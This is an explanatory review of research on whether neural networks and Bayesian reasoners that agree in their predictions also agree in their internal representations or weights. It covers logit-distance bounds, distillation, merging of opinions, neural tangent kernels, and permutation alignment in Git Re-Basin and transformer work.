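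A version with four answers and M = 2 shows how this works. In one model, the unembeddings for cat, dog, ship and truck have length ρ and point north, east, south and west. Each picture's embedding has length 1 and points the same way as the unembedding of its correct answer. The other model is built the same way, except that dog points south and ship points east.

No linear map takes one set of embeddings to the other. Cat and truck haven't moved, so such a map would have to keep north and west where they are. The only linear map of the plane that does this leaves every direction unchanged, but dog has moved from east to south.

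Both models nevertheless make almost the same predictions when ρ is large. For a picture of a cat and ρ = 10, both give "cat" a probability of 0.9999, but one gives "dog" a probability of about 0.00005 and the other about 0.000000002. The KL divergence is only about 0.0005, because it multiplies the difference in log-probability, which is 10, by the tiny probability of "dog". In a simulation by Nielsen's group, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for embeddings that are linear functions of each other, stayed at about 0.001.

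This doesn't contradict the identifiability theorem, because the probabilities are not exactly equal at any finite ρ. As with the exploding weights in the previous section, the counterexample relies on numbers that grow without limit.

Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen's group trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Pictures of trucks lay between those of cars and ships in one run, and between those of cars and horses in another. The two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, more than twice that between a fair coin and one that lands heads nine times in ten. The experiment therefore shows that equally good models can have different representations, but it doesn't show this for models with nearly equal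 predictions.

The same paper defines a distance between models that, when small, does guarantee similar embeddings. For each answer, it scales the log-probability by how much the answer's log-probability relative to y₀ varies over inputs, then measures how far the difference between the two models' scaled values is from being constant. The distance combines the largest of these values over the answers considered with similar terms that swap the roles of inputs and answers, and with a small penalty for differences in scale. If the distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the models' suitably transformed embeddings is at most 2Mε.

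Dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for M = 2 but 0.0005 for M = 1,000. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, much too large for the bound to apply.

Larger networks may come closer to satisfying it. Nielsen and co-authors trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, on an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. The wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar representations. However, the task was very simple, and the experiment doesn't show why width helps.

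### Comparing the scores of unlikely answers

A follow-up by an overlapping group uses a simpler distance. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' raw scores, or logits, after shifting each model's scores so that they average zero for every input. The logit distance is the root-mean-square of the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores. For the four-answer example, it grows as the KL divergence shrinks:

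| Length ρ of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 0.00000004 | 28.3 |

A small logit distance d guarantees that the embeddings are nearly linear functions of each other:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(M·μ)

Here μ is the smallest variance of one model's scores across the M directions in which they vary. If M = 10, μ = 1 and d = 1, the correlation is at least 0.9. The guarantee is weak if the scores hardly vary in some direction, because a small error can distort that direction completely.

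KL divergence gives a guarantee too if no probability in either model falls below some τ > 0 (with τ under ⅓):

d² ≤ (4·(ln τ)²/τ) · KL

But a language model with 50,000 tokens must give at least one of them a probability of 0.00002 or less. Even with τ = 0.00001, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000002 to guarantee a logit distance below 1. The paper shows that the dependence on τ can't be improved much for a measure closely related to KL divergence.

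The choice of distance matters in practice for distillation, in which engineers train a "student" model to copy the outputs of a "teacher". In one experiment, the teacher learned to classify pictures of birds into 33 classes, and also learned an attribute of each picture, such as the colour of the bird's crest. A linear classifier could predict the attribute from the teacher's embeddings with 92% accuracy. The students trained only on the teacher's outputs for the classes.

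Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified 93% of the birds correctly, slightly more than the teacher did. But a linear classifier could recover the attribute from their embeddings only 6% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing. Students trained to match the teacher's scores classified 92% of the birds correctly, and the linear classifier recovered the attribute from their embeddings between 72% and 75% of the time. So the relative scores of unlikely classes held a lot of information about the teacher's representation that the students trained on KL divergence did not learn.

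However, this comparison isn't a clean test of the theorem, because on this dataset the students trained on scores also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise that divergence. Some of their advantage may come from easier optimisation. Nielsen and colleagues also warn that matching the scores of unlikely answers could make a student copy noise. They haven't yet tested the method on language models.

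### The same function with different similarities between inputs

Linear identifiability counts two representations as equivalent if an invertible linear map connects them. Many researchers, especially those who compare networks with brains, use a stricter test. They measure how similar a network's representations of each pair of inputs are, then compare the resulting table with another network's. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study what such comparisons reveal about function, using networks simple enough to solve exactly.

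In a network with two layers and no activation function, a matrix W₁ turns the input into a hidden vector, and a matrix W₂ turns the hidden vector into the output. Suppose the network has to copy the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both matrices leave vectors unchanged, the hidden vectors are also (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Another network could have the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are almost parallel, and recover the inputs with a W₂ whose rows are (1, −10) and (0, 10). The two networks compute the same function, but only the second has nearly the same hidden vector for both inputs.

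Two models can also have identical representations but compute different functions, as happens if we keep W₁ and change W₂ so that it swaps the two outputs.

An invertible matrix connects the hidden vectors of the two copying networks, so linear identifiability would treat them as equivalent. Braun's group show that networks computing the same function may lack even this linear relation, because a hidden layer can also carry information about the input that the output doesn't use. One network's hidden vectors may then contain information that no linear map could recover from the other's. When the group measured how well one network's representations predicted another's, the result depended mainly on whether the networks carried such extra information, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

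Good performance on new data doesn't narrow down the representations either, because it depends only on the function the model computes. The same is true of robustness to random noise in the inputs, measured as the average extra error the noise causes.

Noise in the weights is different. A random change in W₂ has an effect proportional to the size of the hidden vectors, and a random change in W₁ has an effect that W₂ amplifies. With suitably scaled noise, Braun and colleagues show that the average extra error depends on the implementation through

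‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X is the matrix of training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. This is 2 + 2 = 4 for the network that leaves vectors unchanged, and 2.01 + 201, or about 203, for the one with nearly parallel hidden vectors. The networks that minimise this quantity all have the same hidden vectors up to rotation and reflection, so the similarities between inputs are fully determined by the training data. If we know that two such networks fit the same data and are as robust as possible to noise in their weights, we can conclude that their tables of similarities match.

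There is no such theorem for nonlinear networks, but experiments with ReLU networks support the same conclusion. Braun, Grant and Saxe trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its hidden activity on 1,024 training images so that the combined activity formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label on the training set.

They also changed trained networks in ways that exactly preserve the outputs, such as rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding units with outgoing weights of zero. These changes all made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, though duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Another experiment changed the incoming weights only in directions that the training images never use, such as pixels that are always black. This had no effect on the outputs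 for the training images, just as changing the unit max(0, −x) has no effect on positive data, but it increased errors when the inputs contained noise.

The analysis covers all networks that fit the data, however they were found, so it doesn't show whether training finds the robust solutions by itself. Braun and his co-authors suggest that training often favours small weights, either through an explicit penalty or as a side effect of the training method. This would help explain why separately trained networks often develop similar representations.

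## Reasoners who agree in prediction but weigh hypotheses or evidence differently

People who make predictions from uncertain beliefs can also agree about what will happen while disagreeing about why. A Bayesian reasoner divides belief among several hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a weight, which is the probability that the reasoner gives to its being true, and the weights add up to 1. To predict an event E, the reasoner averages the probabilities that the hypotheses give to E:

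P(E) = w₁·p₁(E) + w₂·p₂(E) + …

Here wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i, and pᵢ(E) is the probability of E if that hypothesis is true.

If two reasoners consider the same hypotheses, similar weights guarantee similar predictions. Let the second reasoner have weights vᵢ and predictions Q(E). Then for every event,

|P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ ½ · (|w₁ − v₁| + |w₂ − v₂| + …)

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so if one reasoner puts extra weight on some hypotheses, the other puts the same total extra weight on the rest. This total is half the summed difference between the weights, and the two predictions for E can't differ by more than that. They differ by the full amount only if the hypotheses that one reasoner favours make E certain and those that the other favours make it impossible. For example, predictions from the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) can differ by at most 0.1. The bound holds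 for any number of hypotheses, and E can be an event about the whole future.

### Agreement that leaves the weights far apart

The converse fails even in a simple case. Suppose Ruth and Sam watch someone toss a coin on a table, and they consider three hypotheses:

- A: the coin is balanced, so the probability of heads is 0.5.
- B: the coin is loaded towards heads, but a magnet under the table exactly cancels the loading, so the probability is also 0.5.
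- C: the coin is loaded and there is no magnet, so the probability is 0.9.

Ruth thinks A is nine times as likely as B, and Sam thinks the reverse. They then see 20 tosses, and 10 land heads.

| | A | B | C | Predicted probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, before | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sam, before | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Ruth, after | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.500015 |
| Sam, after | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.500004 |

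By Bayes' rule, each reasoner multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed tosses, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For C that probability is 0.9¹⁰·0.1¹⁰, about 27,000 times smaller than the 0.5²⁰ for A and B, so C's weight falls almost to zero. But A and B give the same probability to every possible sequence of tosses, so the ratio between their weights stays at 9:1 for one reasoner and 1:9 for the other. The reasoners' predictions have become almost identical, while half the summed absolute difference between their weights has risen from 0.67 to 0.8.

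Shared evidence never changes the ratio between two Bayesians' odds, because both multiply their odds by the same number. Ruth's odds on A against C start out 2.25 times as high as Sam's and stay that way. Their weights on C converge only because the evidence makes both odds so large that a factor of 2.25 makes little difference to those weights.

Ruth and Sam agree only about tosses on this table. If someone moves the coin to a table without a magnet, B implies a 0.9 probability of heads, so Ruth predicts heads with probability 0.54 and Sam with probability 0.86.

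Even a single shared observation can end two people's agreement. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, discuss an example like this one. One person thinks a bill has a 0.1 chance of passing, and another thinks 0.9. They are both given the same bet, which depends on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, they win if the bill passes. If it lands tails, they win if the bill fails. Before the toss, both give themselves a 0.5 chance of winning. Once they see the coin land heads, the first person's estimate falls to 0.1 and the second's rises to 0.9.

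### When predictions determine the weights

Equal predictions imply equal weights if only one set of weights can produce each mixture of the hypotheses' predictions. Hypotheses A and B break this condition because they make the same predictions, but hypotheses whose predictions all differ can break it too. Suppose three hypotheses give heads probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Someone who is certain of the second predicts heads with probability 0.5, and so does someone who splits their belief equally between the first and third.

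Asking about two tosses separates these people. The first gives two heads a probability of 0.25, while the second gives it ½·(0.04 + 0.64) = 0.34. For any weights on these hypotheses, there are three equations:

- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1
- 0.2w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.8w₃ = the probability of heads
- 0.04w₁ + 0.25w₂ + 0.64w₃ = the probability of two heads

These equations have only one solution, so the predictions for two tosses determine the weights. The same method works for any finite list of different biases if we use predictions for enough tosses. If these predictions converge, so do the weights, because the solution changes continuously with the numbers on the right-hand side.

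However, even a small difference in predictions may allow a large difference in weights. If the only hypotheses are that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.501, two people whose weights differ by 0.5 will differ by 0.0005 in the probability they give to heads on the next toss.

### Merging of opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two Bayesians who see the same endless stream of evidence will come to agree about the future, under one main condition. Each must give positive probability to every event that the other does, which Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe as agreeing on which events are possible. The two can otherwise start with very different probabilities.

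The theorem covers the whole future, not just the next observation. Let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two reasoners, after n observations, give to the same event about the rest of the sequence. Both reasoners give probability 1 to dₙ going to zero as n grows.

The explanation uses the ratio of the probability that Ruth initially gave to the whole record of tosses to the probability that Sam gave it. In a long run with equal numbers of heads and tails, this ratio settles at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, the ratio of their initial weights on A and B together. Further tosses multiply the ratio by Ruth's current probability for those tosses divided by Sam's. If the ratio hardly changes any more, they must give nearly the same probabilities to what comes next. The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* shows that, under Blackwell and Dubins's condition,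 such a ratio settles at a positive, finite number with probability one.

If the condition holds in only one direction, only one reasoner can be sure of agreement. Suppose the first reasoner thinks that all probabilities of heads between 0 and 1 are equally likely, while the second rules out everything above 0.5. The second is certain that they will merge, but the first gives merging a probability of only 0.5. This is because, if the coin favours heads, no number of tosses can persuade the second reasoner of it, and dₙ goes to 1.

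#### What merging implies about the weights

Ruth and Sam meet the condition, so their predictions merge, but their weights on A and B stay 0.8 apart. The theorem is about observations, and no observation at the table bears on whether there is a magnet. Nielsen and Stewart state a version that assumes the evidence eventually settles every question on which the reasoners have opinions, which excludes questions such as whether A or B is true.

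In other cases merging does bring the weights together. QuantEcon considers a sceptic who initially expects heads with probability 1/9 and an optimist who expects it with probability 8/9. Both spread their belief over every possible bias of the coin. After 600 simulated tosses of a coin with a 0.65 probability of heads, they disagree about the next toss by only about 0.011, but dₙ is still 0.23. dₙ is much larger because it compares their predictions about the whole future, which would reveal the coin's exact bias, and they still disagree about that bias. In this model dₙ always equals the distance between the reasoners' weights, so their predictions about the whole future can't merge unless the weights do.

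Some hypotheses also make different predictions but can't be told apart for certain, even with an endless record. Suppose that on one hypothesis every measurement varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and on the other the nth measurement varies around 2/n with the same standard deviation. After 100 measurements, the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to any future event differ by at most 0.08, and the gap keeps shrinking. The total evidence for one over the other is finite. If Ruth starts with odds of 9:1 between these hypotheses and Sam with 1:9, Ruth's odds remain 81 times as high as Sam's, and neither set of odds goes to zero or infinity. Their predictions merge even though their weights don't, because the hypotheses' own predictions become more and more alike. This can happen even when different weights always give different mixtures of the original predictions.

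Agreement about the near future is easier to get. If the drift is 2/√n instead of 2/n, the hypotheses' predictions for the next measurement still converge, but one could tell from an endless record which hypothesis is true. Two people who are each certain of a different hypothesis will come to agree about the next measurement but never about the whole future. *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) studies a weaker kind of merging, which concerns only near-future events, and shows that it often happens without Blackwell and Dubins's condition.

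#### How much the condition assumes

Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require the condition. If one person gives an event probability 0 and another gives it 0.000001, the condition fails, although they hardly disagree. When there are infinitely many possibilities, as with a continuous quantity, a reasoner can't always avoid giving some of them probability 0. They also point out that merging with probability 1 means that the reasoners themselves are sure they will merge, not that they merge in every possible case, so they could be wrong.

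In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proves a version that doesn't rely on the reasoners' own probabilities. Either two forecasters' predictions converge, or the evidence discredits at least one of the forecasters. Suppose one gives heads a probability of 0.30 on every toss of a coin and the other gives it 0.75. Their predictions never converge, but the proportion of heads can't settle at both numbers, so at least one of them must be wrong.

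### Underdetermination of theory by evidence

Philosophers of science have long discussed cases like A and B, and say that evidence underdetermines a choice between theories if it can't settle which is true. *Earman on Underdetermination and Empirical Indistinguishability* (Douven and Horsten, 1998) examines a precise definition by John Earman. A method takes the evidence so far and returns one hypothesis. It is reliable if, whichever hypothesis is true, it eventually returns that one and keeps returning it. The evidence underdetermines the choice if no reliable method exists. No method is reliable for A and B, because every sequence of tosses that is possible under one is also possible under the other.

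By this standard, tosses also underdetermine the choice between A and C, because a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads could in principle land heads half the time forever. Yet 20 tosses cut the odds on C against A by a factor of about 27,000. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects to treating every logically possible view as reasonable, and this case supports his objection. Someone who still believes in C after a thousand evenly divided tosses is unreasonable, even though the belief is consistent with everything they have seen.

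Bayesian updating can't decide between A and B, because they give every sequence of tosses the same probability. If Sam is unreasonable to prefer B, the fault must be in Sam's initial weights. It would be quite a coincidence for a magnet to cancel the loading exactly, so there is a case for giving B a low weight from the start. The tosses can't support this argument, which is about what people should believe before seeing them.

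Whether two hypotheses have the same observable consequences also depends on what counts as an observation. Earman uses logical symbols to compare two claims that amount to "everyone writes to someone" and "someone writes to no one" in an infinite population. If the evidence consists only of reports on whether one named person writes to another, neither claim implies any particular evidence, although a complete record would show which is true. Earman had proved that having the same observable consequences is enough for underdetermination in theories about unobservable things. He used this example to argue that claims about observable things are less vulnerable to it.

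Douven and Horsten reply that the comparison is unfair, because the proof allows a much richer set of evidence statements than the example does. If "someone writes to someone" also counts as evidence, the two claims no longer have the same consequences, because only the first implies that statement. Douven and Horsten then hold the standard of evidence fixed and still find a difference between observable and theoretical claims, though showing it takes a more elaborate example.

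### Learning which similarities matter

People can also differ in how they weigh the evidence itself. *Second-Order Induction* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) models people who predict from similar past cases and have to learn which similarities matter. In its example, a child judging the quality of a car may treat cars of the same colour as similar, while an adult has learned that the make matters more.

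In the simplest version, a person chooses which attributes to use and predicts a new case by averaging the outcomes of the past cases that match it on all of them. If no past case matches, the prediction is 0.5. To test a choice of attributes, the person leaves out each past case in turn, predicts it from the others, and averages the squared errors. Suppose the past cases are four cars, a red one and a blue one from each of two makes. Both cars of the first make are good (1) and both of the second are bad (0).

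| Attributes used | Prediction for a good car | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0 | 1 |
| Make | 1 | 0 |
| Colour and make | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Using the car's make alone works best. Using both attributes is worse, because no other car matches on both. The model also adds a small penalty for each attribute used, since people prefer simple explanations.

A later version, *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems* (2019), lets every attribute have its own weight. The similarity of two cases x and x′ is

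exp(−w₁(x₁ − x′₁)² − w₂(x₂ − x′₂)² − …)

and the prediction is the average of past outcomes, weighted by similarity. A weight of zero means that the person ignores the attribute, and a large weight means that only cases with nearly the same value count.

With few attributes and many observations, people who learn nearly optimal weights tend to use the same attributes, though the sizes of their weights can differ. Suppose the outcome is a continuous function of a fixed set of attributes, and the cases are independent and cover the whole range of values. As the number of cases grows, it becomes almost certain that every nearly optimal set of weights uses exactly the attributes that affect the outcome. These weights must all be large, but one person's might be 1,000 and another's 10,000. Their predictions still agree because both rely on past cases very close to the new one, and those cases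 have nearly the same outcome as the new one. Argenziano and Gilboa give the example of boiling water, where people can run as many experiments as they like and only temperature, pressure and a few other conditions matter.

Revolutions are the opposite case, with few observations and no clear limit to the attributes that might matter. Suppose historians compare ten attempted revolutions, five of which succeeded, on 5,000 yes-or-no attributes that are really random. Each attribute has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the successes from the failures perfectly, so about ten will do so by luck. Two historians who pick different ones explain the ten outcomes equally well, and neither could explain them better by adding the other's attribute. But they may well make opposite predictions about an eleventh attempt.

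Argenziano and Gilboa prove a general result of this kind. If the number of attributes grows fast enough relative to the number of cases, there are almost certainly different sets of attributes that each do nearly as well as possible, while using all of them together does not. Their two results differ in the number of attributes, and also in that only the first assumes there is a stable rule to learn. So the second result shows that a good fit to the past is weak evidence that people have found such a rule. It doesn't show that they must disagree when a rule exists and there are many attributes.

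Even a unique best set of weights may be hard to find. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that deciding whether any weights achieve a given score is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Two people with the same data may therefore stop at different sets of weights that seem good enough. The proof relies on a fixed penalty for using an attribute at all, and the problem might be easier if the penalty rose gradually from zero with the weight.

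## Networks trained separately from different random starts

Bayesians who start with different beliefs can come to make the same predictions. Similarly, two networks trained from different random seeds start with weights that are far apart but can end up making similar predictions. We can calculate how the weights and predictions change during training for very wide networks, but we have to rely on experiments for networks of ordinary size.

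### Very wide networks

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) show in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that training a very wide network is almost equivalent to training a much simpler model whose output is a linear function of its weights. They assume squared error and small training steps.

1. Let f₀(x) be the output before training, and let ∇f₀(x) be the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight. If training moves the weights by a small amount ω, the output becomes approximately f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·ω.
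2. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the derivative lists of the training examples, so ω is a weighted sum of those lists.
3. A move along ∇f₀(x′) changes the output at x in proportion to K(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x)·∇f₀(x′). This function is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a correction at x′ also changes the output at x.
4. Let X be the training inputs and y their labels. If training continues until the model fits every label, the output at any input x is

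f(x) = K(x,X)K(X,X)⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − K(x,X)K(X,X)⁻¹f₀(X)]

5. K depends on the random starting weights, but it averages over many units. As the width grows, it therefore settles at the same value for every seed.

So if the term in square brackets is zero, all very wide networks of one architecture learn the same function, K(x,X)K(X,X)⁻¹y.

Take a network with one input, n hidden units and the output

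f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ vᵢ·max(0, uᵢx)

If we draw all the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then for large n, K(x, x′) is x·x′ when the two inputs have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. If the output also starts at zero and we train on a single example, x = 1 with the label 6, the formula gives 6x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, which is the function 6·max(0, x).

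| Hidden units | Change in output at x = 1 | Distance the weights move | Length of the weight vector | Relative movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 6 | 141 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 6 | 1,414 | 0.4% |
| 100,000,000 | 6 | 6 | 14,142 | 0.04% |

The output changes by 6 at every width, but the relative movement of the weights goes to zero as the network gets wider. With a million units, a typical weight moves by a few thousandths. These small shifts have a large effect because they all push the output in the same direction.

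A second network with a million units, trained from another random start, ends up computing nearly the same function as the first, but their weights are about 2,000 apart. Long random vectors are nearly always almost perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between the two networks' starting weight vectors is typically about 0.001, compared with 1 for identical vectors. Training rotates each vector by at most 6/1,414 of a radian, so it can't change the cosine by more than about 0.01.

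In this example, most of the distance comes from the order in which the hidden units are numbered. Each unit has just two weights, and among a million units drawn from the same distribution, nearly every unit in one network has a close match in the other. But in deep networks, most of the distance can remain even after reordering. The weights between two hidden layers of 1,000 units form a matrix with a million entries. Its rows and columns can be reordered in about 10⁵¹³⁵ ways, which is far too few to make a million random entries match. Even with the best order, the cosine between two such random matrices would be at most about 0.15. So very wide deep networks can compute the same function with weights that no reordering brings close together.

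#### Why the output has to start at zero

The term in square brackets is what remains of the initial random function after training. In the example, an ordinary random start gives the network one random slope for positive inputs and another for negative inputs. Training on x = 1 changes the first slope to 6 but leaves the second unchanged, because the kernel between inputs of opposite signs is zero. Two trained networks therefore agree on positive inputs, but their outputs at x = −1 typically differ by about 1. Making the networks wider doesn't reduce this gap.

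One way to make a network's output start at zero is to subtract the initial output from the model. Another is to create the hidden units in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so that their contributions cancel at the start of training. Ordinary training does neither, so even infinitely wide networks would normally disagree away from the training data.

#### How close real networks come to this limit

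Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits. As the width n grew, the relative change in the weights shrank like 1/√n in the first and last layers and like 1/n between hidden layers. They also found that the linear model closely matched the training of some practical networks, including a wide residual network (an image classifier whose layers add their results to their inputs).

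They acknowledge Chizat and colleagues' objection that this "lazy" regime may be too simple to describe realistic networks. With a fixed kernel, the network hardly changes which features of the input it responds to, yet learning useful features is often considered a main strength of deep networks.

The linear model also implies that if two runs start from slightly different weights and train on the same data in the same order, the difference between them can't grow. But in *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that changing one starting weight in an image classifier of ordinary width led to clearly different solutions. At least the beginning of such training is therefore far from the linear regime.

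### Perpendicular weights and different answers

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, wanted to explain why averaging the predictions of several networks works so well even when the networks differ only in their random seeds. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, which reached accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. For pairs of trained networks, they measured the cosine similarity between the weights and the proportion of images that the two networks labelled differently.

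Networks trained from different seeds had essentially perpendicular weights, and their predictions differed much more than those of two snapshots from a single run. Snapshots could be far apart in weight space and still make similar predictions. On photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data, a measure of the spread among five sets of predictions was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 for snapshots of one run.

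We can't tell from the cosine whether two runs found different solutions, because a network and a copy with its hidden units randomly reordered would also have nearly perpendicular weights. The disagreement in predictions is better evidence, since reordering the units doesn't change what a network predicts.

Fort and colleagues give a formula for how often two networks would disagree if their errors were independent. For two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, it predicts disagreement on about 19% of images. The real networks disagreed less than the formula predicts, so they shared some of their errors.

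Fort and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. Each change made the predictions differ, but changing the starting weights had a larger effect. Two runs with the same starting weights and the same data still gave slightly different predictions on a graphics processor, because its calculations weren't exactly repeatable. On Google's TPU, another type of chip, such runs always produced the same function.

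Earlier researchers had found curved paths through weight space that connect separately trained networks without passing through high error. Fort and colleagues followed such a path and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant while the predictions gradually changed. So a path of accurate models can connect two networks that make different predictions.

Researchers still explain the success of averaging this way. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes networks from different seeds as reaching distinct solutions separated by barriers of high error.

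### Reordering one network to match another

A barrier is the extra loss that appears when we average two models' weights. Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two models that perform about equally well. The straight line between them consists of the weighted averages (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B for λ from 0 to 1. The barrier is the highest loss along this line minus the average loss at its two ends. If it is close to zero, the models are linearly connected.

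Relabelling hidden units can by itself create a barrier. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) computes x. Its two hidden units have incoming weights of 1 and −1, and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. If we swap the units, the network still computes x, but all four weights change sign. Averaging the weights of the two networks therefore gives a network whose weights are all zero, and which outputs 0 for every input. For inputs distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, the barrier in mean squared error is ⅓, and it disappears when we swap the units back.

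In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in the order of their hidden units explain most barriers between real networks. According to *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), the conjecture is that the hidden units of most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on small random batches of examples, can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of those networks.

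We could make this precise by asking for an order of the units that works for each pair of networks, or for one order per network that works for a whole collection at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes several such properties from the one in the original conjecture. Oddly, the original property implies that networks are already connected by a chain of straight segments before anyone reorders their units. Experiments on pairs of networks therefore test only part of what people mean when they cite the conjecture.

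#### Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to find a good order:

- **Activation matching** pairs units that respond similarly to the same training examples.
- **Weight matching** pairs units with similar weights and uses no data. It improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes.
- **Learned matching** searches for the order that gives the average of the two models the lowest loss. It gave the best results but was by far the slowest.

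Finding the order of units that best matches two networks' weights is NP-hard when the networks have more than two layers, so weight matching may not find it. But weight matching usually finishes within seconds or a few minutes, and its results were nearly as good as learned matching's.

On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between two separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for wide enough versions of the ResNet20 network, but not for the standard width. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that wider networks would reduce it further.

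"Git Re-Basin" reports finding no linear connectivity early in training, with it appearing only gradually later. The paper also constructs a counterexample with good solutions that no reordering of hidden units can linearly connect. SGD didn't find those solutions, so they don't refute the conjecture, but they show that connectivity depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

The conjecture is nearly impossible to refute by experiment because a network's units can be ordered in far too many ways to check. ResNet50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ possible orders. In the narrow networks, either the search missed an order that works or the networks differ in ways that reordering can't undo.

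A zero barrier doesn't show that two models compute the same function, either. In another experiment, Ainsworth and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 photographs so that one network trained mostly on the first 50 classes and the other mostly on the last 50. After alignment, an average of the two had a lower test loss than either network, although it wasn't more accurate. If the aligned networks had been identical, their average would have had the same loss.

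### Transformers need rotations as well

Later research has broadly supported the idea that symmetries hide connections between solutions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that linear connectivity typically fails for the raw weights but often appears after accounting for symmetries. For transformers, reordering alone isn't enough to reveal this connectivity.

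A transformer passes a vector from layer to layer for each position in the text, and each layer adds something to it. Before using the vector, a layer rescales it to a standard length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so we can rotate all these vectors in the same way and adjust the surrounding matrices to cancel the rotation. The model's outputs stay the same, but almost all its weights change. (Some transformers also subtract the vector's average, but one can rewrite them in this form.)

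*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* describes a test of this on small six-layer models. The separately trained image classifiers used vectors with 256 entries, and two GPT-2-style language models used vectors with 512. For each pair of models, the researchers aligned the units, the attention heads and the vectors between layers, then measured the barrier on test data.

| Method | Images, 10 classes | Images, 100 classes | Text |
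|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Weight matching here also allows rotations. With learned rotations, the image classifiers could be averaged in any proportion without extra loss. The language models improved a lot but still had a loss barrier of 0.41. This multiplies perplexity by about 1.5 at the worst point on the line between the two models, compared with about 77 without alignment.

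Learned matching uses the task to find an alignment, so it searches for a good average rather than neutrally measuring similarity. But the alignments in the table don't change what either model computes, so the zero barriers are real. Learned matching kept the units and heads in essentially the same order as weight matching, and most of the improvement came from small adjustments to the rotation. This shows that an imperfect alignment can easily look like a difference between models.

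We don't know whether imperfect alignment also causes the remaining barrier between the language models. Both models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers compared only one pair.

### Fifty language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of how much language models' behaviour varies between seeds. It added 45 models to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the training texts were shuffled into batches. Every run had 143,000 steps of about two million tokens.

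Models of the same size generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, whatever their seed. The exceptions were two of the ten runs with 410 million weights, which had spikes in training loss and ended up with unusually low accuracy.

Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For most of training, κ between models trained from different seeds was about 0.5. If two models would choose the same answer 25% of the time by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree 62.5% of the time.

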